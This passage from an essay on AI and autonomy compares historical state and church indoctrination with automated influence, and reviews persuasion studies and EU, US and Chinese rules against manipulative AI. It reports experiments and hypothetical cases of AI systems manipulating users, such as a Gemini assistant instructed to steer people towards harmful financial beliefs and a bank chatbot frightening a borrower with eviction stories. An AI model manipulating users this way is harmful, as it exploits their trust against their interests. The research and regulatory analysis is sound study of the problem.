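States and churches shaped people's beliefs and choices long before computers, so a sceptic can say that automation is only a new means of doing the same thing. Danaher takes this objection seriously. People are born into allegiances they didn't choose, and others try to sell them ideologies all their lives. Anyone who counts the dangers of a new technology but ignores those of existing arrangements is biased towards the status quo. An app could even weaken an older influence by giving people information that leads them to question beliefs inherited from their families. Danaher's test is whether automated interference affects people differently, since tools that work differently can produce the same result.

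### How states and churches interfered

England's Test Act of 1673 required anyone who took public office to receive communion in the Church of England and reject the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation. The act kept out Catholics, but some Protestant dissenters took Anglican communion once to qualify, then returned to their own chapels. Parliament dropped the communion requirement in 1828.

The Catholic Church also tried to control what people read. From 1559 to 1966 it kept an Index of Forbidden Books, which came to include works by John Locke and John Stuart Mill. Catholics needed permission to read a listed book, and they risked excommunication for reading some of them without it. But the list was public, so people could find out which books the Church was keeping from them.

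Confession gave the Church a way to influence people one at a time. In 1215 a Church council ordered every adult Christian to confess to a priest at least once a year or be barred from church and denied Christian burial. The priest asked about the person's circumstances, gave advice and set a suitable penance. The same council ruled that a priest who revealed a confession would lose his office and do penance in a monastery for life.

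Schools reached people as children. In 1763 Prussia ordered parents to send their children to school from about age five to thirteen, and much of the teaching was religious. Some states watched adults through informers. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one staff member or informer for every 70 people.

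People who still refused to conform could go to prison. The English preacher John Bunyan spent twelve years in jail from 1660 for holding unlicensed religious meetings. He could have gone home much sooner if he had promised to stop preaching.

### What Locke and Mill objected to

Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) argues that governments should not use force in matters of religion. His best-known reason is that force doesn't change beliefs. A magistrate can take a dissenter's property or lock him up, but the dissenter will believe something new only if he is persuaded. At most, he will attend the approved church and keep his old beliefs, as some dissenters did when they took communion to get a job.

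Locke also argued that rulers are no better than anyone else at finding the true religion. Rulers disagree about religion, so if everyone had to follow their ruler, people's salvation would depend on where they were born. A church, in his view, is a voluntary society that may expel members but may not take away their property or civil rights. He did not extend toleration to atheists or to people whose religion bound them to obey a foreign ruler, which most readers have taken to mean Catholics.

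The Anglican clergyman Jonas Proast replied in 1690 that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argued in 1988 that although a government can't command a belief, it can ban the books and teachers that lead people to beliefs it dislikes.

This reply matters a great deal for automated influence. A video feed that stops showing Lena cookery clips doesn't order her to believe or want anything, and neither does a chatbot that fills a conversation with factual claims. So Locke's argument about force gives no reason to expect these methods to fail, and the persuasion experiments show that some of them succeed. His argument about rulers applies better, because companies have no special insight into politics or the good life, and it would be odd if people's opinions depended on which assistant came with their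 phone.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use power over adults against their will, whether through law or public disapproval, only to prevent harm to others. One of Mill's examples was Thomas Pooley, whom a Cornish court sentenced in 1857 to 21 months in prison for writing offensive words about Christianity on a gate. But Mill thought such cases had become rare in England, and that fear of disapproval now silenced far more people than the courts did.

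Social pressure worried Mill because it "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. A law covers particular acts, while neighbours and employers can object to anything about how a person lives. Social pressure works best on people who depend on others for an income, and Mill thought that denying people a living was as effective as imprisoning them. He wrote that people who live under this pressure for long enough stop asking what they would prefer and ask what is usual for someone in their position, until they hardly have any wishes that depart from custom.

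That last claim describes a preference shift, more than a century before recommender systems existed. Mill's fear of pressure on people's income also fits the Uber drivers who lost their accounts. His fear that everyone would become alike fits less well. It was why he wanted the state to require education but not to provide most of it. A Victorian town pushed all its residents towards the same habits, whereas a feed can push one user towards jazz and another towards quarrels. Automated systems might therefore leave society as varied as before while giving individuals less say in how they differ.

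### Old and new methods side by side

The table compares the typical methods of states and churches with those of companies that run automated systems. There are exceptions in every row.

| | States and churches | Companies with automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Obedience, loyalty or correct belief | Usually revenue |
| Visibility | Public rules, but secret informers | Often hidden in rankings, defaults and prices |
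| Tailoring | Mostly by creed or rank; individual in confession | Often individual |
| Feedback | Months to generations | Seconds to weeks |
| Cost per person | High, because each case takes someone's time | Low, once the company has an audience |
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from office, prison, death | Higher prices, lost income, lost access |
| Exit | Emigration or conversion, often dangerous | Usually legal, sometimes costly |
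| Accountability | Elections and courts in some states, little in others | Customers, regulators and courts |

The Church cared what people believed, while a video app earns the same whether a user watches cooking or arguments, provided she keeps watching. The company's indifference leaves room for many ways of life, but it also means that nobody there has to defend the tastes its users end up with. Critics of the app therefore lack the kind of stated doctrine that religious dissenters could at least attack in pamphlets.

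Visibility matters because people can't resist what they don't notice. Bunyan knew who had locked him up, why, and what he would have to promise to get out. The drivers whose data General Motors sold didn't know that anyone was scoring them. Older methods could be secret too, as in East Germany, but a state that wants people to obey a rule normally has to tell them what the rule is, while a company that wants people to click on something doesn't have to tell them so.

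Past states and churches were mostly less accountable than the companies that deploy AI today. A sixteenth-century reader could not challenge the Catholic Church's Index of banned books in an independent court, whereas Uber drivers took the company to court and won. Modern democracies are a fairer comparison, and they are more accountable than these companies in one respect: citizens can vote out the people who make the rules, while users have no vote on who runs OpenAI or Meta.

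### Is any of this new?

Churches could also tailor their influence to individuals. A good confessor knew his parishioners' weaknesses better than most software does, and could raise the right fear at the right moment. AI differs partly in how much time it can give each person. If a priest gave each of 500 adult parishioners ten minutes a year, it would take him about 83 hours. Someone who talks to an AI assistant for ten minutes a day spends about 61 hours a year with it, and the assistant can talk to millions of other people at the same time.

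Software can also learn from all of these conversations together. A priest had to keep confessions secret, so he could share what he learned from one frightened parishioner with other priests only as general advice. Lena's bank could record which warning made her borrow and try it on similar customers the next evening.

Danaher is unsure whether personalisation is on balance good or bad for autonomy. Personalisation would be good if it helped people act on the preferences they endorse on reflection, but many tools cater to impulses instead. It may also make resistance harder. Parishioners who all resented the same tithe could complain together, while customers who each see a different price may not realise they share a grievance. Danaher also notes that people can exaggerate how personal these tools are, because most rely on patterns in very large groups. The persuasion experiments support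 that caution, since personal details added very little to a model's effect.

The sceptic also points out that advertising is old, and for persuasion alone, the sceptic is largely right that the difference is one of degree. In the 1920s the makers of Listerine sold mouthwash by telling women that bad breath would keep them single, which is similar to telling a borrower about evictions. In the persuasion experiments, a conversation was more effective than a fixed message, but not overwhelmingly so. But a magazine that ran a mouthwash advertisement did not also hold the reader's salary, pay her bills and decide which other brands she saw. Lena's assistant combines persuasion with control over her options, and she asks it for advice because she trusts it.

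The sceptic's strongest point is about prisons. No app can lock up a preacher for twelve years, and prison takes away nearly all of a person's options at once. Companies can do serious harm without it, as Mill's remark about earning one's bread suggests. A driver who loses a ride-hailing account may be unable to pay the rent. But this is less grave than imprisonment, because the driver can still look for other work, see friends and criticise the company in public, which most prisoners of conscience could not do.

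Powerful companies also predate the internet. Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* compares two nineteenth-century railway systems. The Russian state chose routes that let it move troops quickly and tied the provinces to the capital. In the United States, private companies built the lines with help from public subsidies and land grants, and came to fix freight rates, lobby legislatures and decide which regions prospered. A farmer with one railway nearby depended on it much as a translator may depend on one AI model. This example suggests that private power over whole populations is not new. But many farmers had good reason to complain about the railways, so it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion that there is little to worry about.

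Danaher is largely unpersuaded that a few technology companies hold unprecedented power. The Catholic Church once helped to structure the choices of many Europeans "from dawn to dusk and birth to death". A typical European today gets news, advice and entertainment from far more sources, and power is more divided. Danaher wrote this in 2019, when people used separate apps for separate tasks. Technology companies' power would be more like the Church's if one assistant handled most of a person's day, or if most assistants relied on the same few models. A person can still use one company's chatbot, another's search engine and no assistant at all.

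Danaher finds speed and scale the most convincing difference. People have learned to deal with interference from other people, who act slowly enough for a target to notice and respond, but software can change its approach before the user has recognised the last one. The contest between AI and expert debaters is some evidence for this, since the AI's lead came mostly from speed and volume.

But the small effects in the six-month feed experiment suggest that speed doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. Danaher's argument seems sound for quick choices, such as whether to accept a loan tonight, and weaker for settled convictions.

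### Private power and theories built around the state

Locke's main concern was how rulers used force, and much of the later writing about freedom also starts from the state. In *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, Hoye and Monaghan argue that this has left critics badly prepared for surveillance on the internet, where both governments and corporations hold arbitrary power. Liberals tend to treat surveillance as an invasion of privacy that needs oversight or consent, which helps little when users have clicked "agree". Writers influenced by Michel Foucault are better at describing how people come to monitor and discipline themselves, but they have not been able to say whether or why this makes anyone less free.

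Hoye and Monaghan therefore turn to Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher explains the idea's appeal with one of Pettit's examples, Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a banker, adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything a banker's wife might want. But the law allows him to stop her, so she must stay within limits he accepts. Someone who looked only for interference by the state would find nothing wrong in the house. Danaher thinks people who live among data-gathering systems are in a similar position.

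The charge that liberals overlook private power is too sweeping. Mill wrote at length about the power of neighbours, customers and employers, and mainstream liberals have long wanted the state to restrain such power. But Mill did not foresee private influence that one organisation can adjust. The owner of X can change its ranking algorithm overnight, whereas no single neighbour could change what a Victorian town disapproved of.

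Hoye and Monaghan think surveillance is more like Mill's neighbours than this suggests. They call its power "functionally agentless", meaning that so many organisations collect and share data with so much secrecy and duplication that no single one makes much difference. If they are right, Pettit's theory needs revising, because it says only agents can dominate people. Danaher is not persuaded, because groups can be agents and it is unclear what people gain by calling a system dominating if nobody can change it. The General Motors case supports Danaher, because the FTC could identify a responsible company even though the data had passed through several organisations.

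Hoye and Monaghan's other criticism is harder to answer. They argue that surveillance weakens the protection republicans usually hope to get from dividing power, where a regulator watches the companies and a court watches the regulator. If every institution can gather data cheaply and benefits from having more, competition between them produces more surveillance. Danaher tends to agree, but points out that some activists want ordinary people to use the same cheap tools to watch those in power, as bystanders do when they film the police.

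Governments already use systems that companies built. Danaher cites software that predicts where crimes will happen and software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. A report that the US Director of National Intelligence declassified in 2023 confirmed that American intelligence agencies buy commercially available data about people. China's courts likewise rely on railways and airlines to enforce their blacklist.

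The fact that companies have no prisons is less reassuring when states can obtain their data. A state that once needed an informer in every block of flats can now ask a company for a person's messages and movements, and learn things no informer would have noticed. It still has police and jails. Citizens need a state strong enough to restrain companies, but that same state may want the companies' data. In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), Danaher argues for broader ideas of both freedom and algorithmic governance, partly to show that such systems can liberate people as well as enslave them. For instance, a tax office that uses software to catch fraud by the rich may reduce one kind of private power while increasing the state's own.

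### What indoctrination in schools achieved

The effect of schooling on the young is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the time, though historians have often assumed that states could mould them. Two studies isolate the effect well enough to give some idea of its size.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, at least half a century after the Nazi regime fell, to compare Germans who grew up under it with those born earlier or later. Nazi schools taught racial hatred across the curriculum, and young people had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. The study classed people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. Among people born outside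 the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. Those born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjustment for education and other characteristics.

The increase was largest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before the First World War. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that indoctrination worked best when it confirmed existing prejudice. They found much less evidence that exposure to Nazi media or the strength of the local party made a difference, and think schooling probably mattered more than radio or cinema.

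The study can't fully isolate the effect of schooling, because people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger as children, which may have affected their attitudes. The link with earlier local voting makes it more likely that antisemitic teaching played a part, since there is no obvious reason wartime hardship alone would have produced that pattern.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes a cleaner comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years, always starting with the entering class, so students one year apart in the same province could have entirely different books. The education ministry had said that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking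 University.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. The government had wanted all these changes. But the books had no statistically significant effect on students' sense of national identity, and they shifted support for environmental protection in the opposite direction from what the government intended, perhaps because students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth.

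Changes in behaviour were less consistent. Students who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, which fits their views on markets, but they were not significantly more active in politics. Cantoni and colleagues point out that students in Beijing had few opportunities for political activity.

These students were among the most academically successful in the country, could read other views online and presumably knew that the Communist Party had a say in their textbooks. Many of their attitudes still changed, which suggests that people should not rely on awareness alone as a defence. However, students in such a competitive system may study their textbooks unusually closely.

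### Measuring persuasion on a common scale

In 2010 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a measure for comparing different kinds of persuasion. The persuasion rate is the share of people who change their behaviour because a message reached them, among those who would not have acted that way without it. The formula is

f = (T − C) / (E − D) × 1 / (1 − B)

where T and C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks. E and D are the shares of those groups whom the message reached, and B is the share who would have done it with no message at all. If nobody in the control group received the message, B is the same as C.

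One of their examples was an American experiment on getting people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% among people canvassers tried to visit and 44.8% among the rest, but the canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list. Dividing the 2.4-point difference by 0.279 gives an increase in turnout of 8.6 points among the people reached. Since 55.2% of people would not have voted without a visit, the persuasion rate is 8.6 / 55.2, or about 16%.

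The persuasion rate is simpler to calculate for the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because everyone in the treatment group talked to a persuading model and nobody in the control group did. The model raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the larger experiment and 12.8 in the smaller one. The rate also depends on how many people would have signed anyway.

| Assumed share who would have signed anyway | Persuasion rate, larger experiment | Persuasion rate, other experiment |
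|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.7% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| 40% | 32.8% | 21.3% |

In the larger experiment, the model therefore persuaded at least a fifth of the people who would not otherwise have signed. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the formula counts a supporter who had never got round to signing in the same way as a converted opponent. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model changed the minds of a fifth of the cause's opponents.

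The same formula gives a rate of only about 6% for Nazi indoctrination, if we treat everyone born in the 1930s as reached and everyone else as not reached (5.8 percentage points divided by the 96.4% who would not otherwise have been committed antisemites). That is about a third of the rate for seven minutes with a chatbot, but it would be absurd to conclude that the chatbot is three times as powerful as a childhood under the Nazis.

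One problem is that the outcomes are very different. Signing a petition against factory farming takes a minute and may express a view the person has held for years, whereas the German survey measured extreme hostility on three separate questions. The comparison groups differ too. The petition experiments compared people who had heard an appeal with people who had not. In the German survey, the comparison groups were older people, who had also lived through Nazi propaganda, but as adults, and younger people, who went to schools that rejected it. The 6% is therefore only the extra effect of growing up at the worst time.

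The effects also lasted for very different periods. People signed the petitions straight after the conversation, while the Germans answered their questions 50 to 60 years later. Average attitudes show this better than the share of extremists. On the broader measure of antisemitism, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, about 6% of its length. The AI's effect in the contest with human experts fell from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9 within ten months. These scales measure different beliefs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a conversation has a larger immediate effect and a childhood of indoctrination has a much larger long-term effect.

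Finally, a persuasion rate covers only the people a message reaches. A campaign may struggle to get voters to talk to its chatbot, but compulsory schooling reaches nearly every child, so a rate of 6% means it persuades about 6% of all children. An AI assistant that children used every day could have a similar reach, but no trial has followed children using one for years. The eight-week trial of covert AI persuasion found little effect, but it was too short to show what years of use in childhood would do.

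## What laws, warnings and design changes do against each threat

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, including two kinds of manipulation. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

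The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out what a regulator would have to show about Lena's loan under the ban on manipulative techniques. The bank must have used an AI system that used a prohibited technique. The technique must have substantially reduced her ability to make an informed decision, so that she took a loan she would otherwise have refused. That decision must have caused her significant harm or been likely to.

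The eviction stories would probably meet all of these conditions except the last. It wouldn't matter that nobody at the bank had thought of evictions, because the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback. The chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained could also fall under the ban if its makers had taken no proper precautions. Telling Lena what it was doing wouldn't protect the bank either, because the ban covers techniques that people can't resist even when they know about them. The law is closer here to Klenk's account of manipulation than to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, which requires hidden influence.

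Harm is harder to establish. Suppose Lena didn't need the money and borrows €5,000 over three years at 12% interest, which costs her about €980. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists factors regulators should consider, including the severity, reversibility and scale of the harm and the vulnerability of the person. For someone with a steady salary, €980 may well not count as significant. If the bank did the same to 100,000 customers, they would pay €98 million in total, which would give a regulator a better case. But the Commission wants the bans read narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the act's highest fines.

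BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the consumer federation produced with law students at Sciences Po, objects that this threshold in effect permits manipulation up to a point. The gap matters most for companion chatbots, where harm tends to be psychological and to build up slowly. The Commission counts psychological harm, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users so dependent that they may become suicidal. But coming to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, as some participants did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, would probably fall below the threshold. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't help much either because, as BEUC points out, it leaves out loneliness and grief, which are obvious reasons to use a companion app.

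Article 5 therefore covers outcome harm but little process harm. This is defensible, because a ban on every attempt to get around someone's reasoning would cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. Older consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't, even if the harm isn't significant. Lena's bank could break that law without breaking the AI Act. A chatbot that covertly influenced her political views without selling anything would be much harder to challenge under either law.

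### Enforcement and the largest models

The AI Act leaves enforcement of Article 5 mainly to national authorities, and many governments have been slow to set them up. Each government had to name a contact point by August 2025, but Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted eight out of 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows none to the wording on manipulation.

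No regulator seems to have announced a fine under the manipulation bans yet. The best-known European penalty against a companion app came under data protection law. In 2025 Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it had no proper legal basis for using people's data and did too little to check their ages.

Separate rules apply to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three others: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Signatories must test their models, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and add safeguards or hold back a model that exceeds that level. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it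 must still assess and reduce such risks. The European Commission has been able to investigate and penalise the companies since 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports.

The code covers strategic attempts to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It would not apply to a model that frightened one borrower, but it might apply to one that could frighten millions of people. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They think tests before release must also look for manipulative attempts, although their own results show that the number of attempts is a poor predictor of success.

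### Reminders that a companion is a machine

Since August 2026, companies in the EU have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Two American states have similar rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours that the user is talking to an AI. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break. Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

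The suicide procedures could save lives. The reminders that users are talking to an AI are less promising, because few users think otherwise. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI and still became attached to it. An early version of the California bill addressed the problem more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

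Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further. They would bar companies from designing humanlike chatbots to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and from using emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions. Companies would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave. They would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, but they could use the same assessments to make users more dependent.

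### A warning before the conversation

Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't warn them that it may be used to influence them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

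The 3,208 American participants each took part in one of two experiments. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Randomly selected participants saw the warning first.

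The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%), though this was only about two points on a 100-point scale. In the Grok experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. Trust in generative AI in general fell by less than one point, which could easily have been chance.

It is less clear whether the warning also made good arguments less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand did not test helpful persuasion, such as a chatbot correcting a false belief about vaccines, and they say that future work should. Their results give some reason for concern that warned people might also learn less from accurate chatbots, because the reduction in persuasion did not vary detectably across topics or between factual and emotional appeals.

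Warnings don't always work, either. In the essay-writing study described earlier, telling people that the software's suggestions were biased made no difference. This may be because people have less to argue against when a program finishes their sentence than they do in a debate.

### Labels during the conversation

*The Hidden Puppet Master* described assistants that steered people towards a hidden incentive. Its follow-up, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), introduced a chat window that exposes such an assistant during the conversation. After the third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag shows the phrase in question, the tactic's name and the incentive it may serve. A summary gives the share of replies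 that used a tactic.

The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States and analysed results for 488. Each participant chose a topic they felt unsure about and sent seven to ten messages to a version of Gemini. The model had instructions to steer everyone towards something harmful, such as risky decisions with their savings. People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points people moved without them.

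The labels also lowered trust in the assistant. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it had good intentions dropped from 5.0 to 3.5 with the labels, and people found its advice more biased and less helpful. They were also less inclined to follow the advice, though this difference was smaller than the drop in trust. The distrust was deserved, because the assistant was working against them. But the experiment included no honest assistant, so it can't show whether people would also have distrusted good advice if the window had labelled it by mistake.

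Part of the 78% may reflect what people thought they were supposed to say. Someone who has just read a notice about manipulation may be reluctant to report having changed their mind. Smith and colleagues also tested the notice, tags and summary together, so the notice alone might account for much of the effect. Users still went along with the chatbot without resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

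A bigger obstacle is that the labels came from the assistant itself. Before each reply, it chose a tactic and an incentive, and the window displayed that plan. The team had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. An independent browser extension therefore couldn't yet identify tactics reliably. Companies could disclose their systems' hidden goals, but those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so voluntarily. The result is better evidence for requiring companies to disclose what their assistants are trying to achieve than for selling users a manipulation detector.

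### Limits on scores and automated penalties

Coercion works through penalties, so the relevant laws limit what companies and governments may penalise and how. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans both from social scoring, which means using AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly. The ban applies if the bad treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

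This is similar to the earlier test of whether a condition is related to the service. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the ban would cover, for example, a life insurer that uses spending data from a bank to set premiums. A car insurer that sets prices by speed and braking would normally be allowed, because that data is relevant to the risk. Ordinary credit scoring also remains legal if it follows other laws.

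The ban does much less to prevent penalties for refusing. An insurer can charge everyone without a tracker $600 extra based on that single choice, without scoring anyone. A points scheme that clerks run with a spreadsheet would also fall outside the ban, which applies only when AI plays an important role in the score. Stricter duties will apply to AI used for credit, hiring, managing workers, and pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The July 2026 amendments delayed these duties until December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

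Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it. The EU's Court of Justice has read the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result.

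These rights would help a driver whom an app has wrongly accused of fraud, as they helped the Uber drivers. But they don't make a harsh rule milder, so if an insurer correctly applies an excessive surcharge, a human reviewer can confirm it. The rights also may not cover small penalties, since a $2 charge for a late-night trip hardly has a significant effect by itself.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps stronger protection. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform may not let software alone suspend or close a worker's account, and it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotions or private conversations. It prohibits automated systems that put undue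 pressure on workers who count as employees, which is closer to a rule against coercion than anything in the GDPR.

Much will depend on what national courts and labour inspectors count as undue pressure. Drivers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait, because people generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

### Which remedies give people control

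A person under a company's uncontrolled power can try to escape it or gain some say over it. The table sorts the main legal remedies into these two groups.

| Remedy | What a person can do | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Take records to another provider | Exit |
| Interoperability | Leave and still reach people who stayed | Exit |
| Notice of changes | Prepare, or cancel before the change | Exit |
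| Appeal | Get a particular decision reversed | Control over one decision |
| A feed without profiling | Turn off personalised ranking | Control within the company's menu |
| Agreement with a works council | Block or change a monitoring system, through representatives | Shared control over the rules |

The GDPR lets people take the data they have provided to a company, including records of what they did, but not what the company has inferred from it. Lena could move her bills and messages to a new assistant, while her old provider could keep its conclusion that she cares mostly about price, which she would be glad to leave behind.

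Interoperability helps more when people stay on a service because their friends do. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to let smaller messaging services connect to them, so that someone can leave without losing touch with everyone. The duty doesn't cover social media posts, which Aytac's campaigner needs to reach an audience.

Under EU consumer law, a company that changes a digital service in a way that hurts a customer more than slightly must usually give reasonable notice and let the customer cancel free of charge. This rule fits the removal of GPT-4o, but it doesn't give customers a right to get the old model back, so it is little help to someone whose companion existed only in that model.

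Requiring platforms to explain their decisions and hear appeals makes individual decisions less arbitrary, but the company still writes the rules it applies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and larger ones must consider complaints without relying on software alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

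The same act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. The right is limited, because the company designs both feeds and, in the experiment on X, people who turned the algorithm off kept the views they had held while it was on.

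In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas argues that developers should "design for non-domination", which means attending to law, politics and ownership as well as software. German workplaces offer a model, because an employer there can't introduce software that monitors staff unless the elected works council agrees or an arbitration panel settles the matter. Workers therefore have influence over how they are monitored before the monitoring starts. The Platform Work Directive offers a weaker version of this by requiring platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems. Chatbot users have nothing similar, and it would be harder to arrange because they live in many countries and mostly don't know one another.

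### Does this only move power to the state?

Critics can object that these rules replace domination by companies with domination by whoever enforces the rules. An official who decides what counts as manipulation could find it in the opposition's chatbots and overlook it in the government's. The European Commission both writes the guidelines on manipulation and enforces the rules for the largest models. The AI Act doesn't apply to national security, so it restrains companies more than intelligence services. China's draft rules on companion chatbots included protections for lonely users, but also required companies to use training data in line with "core socialist values".

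Republican theorists like Pettit reply that companies already have this power, and that doing nothing leaves it with them. A state's power is less arbitrary if it acts under published laws, independent courts can overrule it and voters can remove the people in charge. Meta could challenge its fine in court, whereas GPT-4o's users had nowhere to appeal. The reply is convincing only to the extent that these checks work, so it is much stronger in a country with independent courts than in China.

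Officials need far more discretion to decide which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable than to enforce a right to receive written reasons or to take one's records elsewhere. This is the best argument for keeping the significant-harm threshold in Article 5, despite the gap it leaves. Legislators could narrow the gap with less risk by making companies disclose what they have set their systems to maximise. Disclosure would have exposed the bank's interest in frightened customers without requiring an official to judge how much fear was reasonable in Lena's case.
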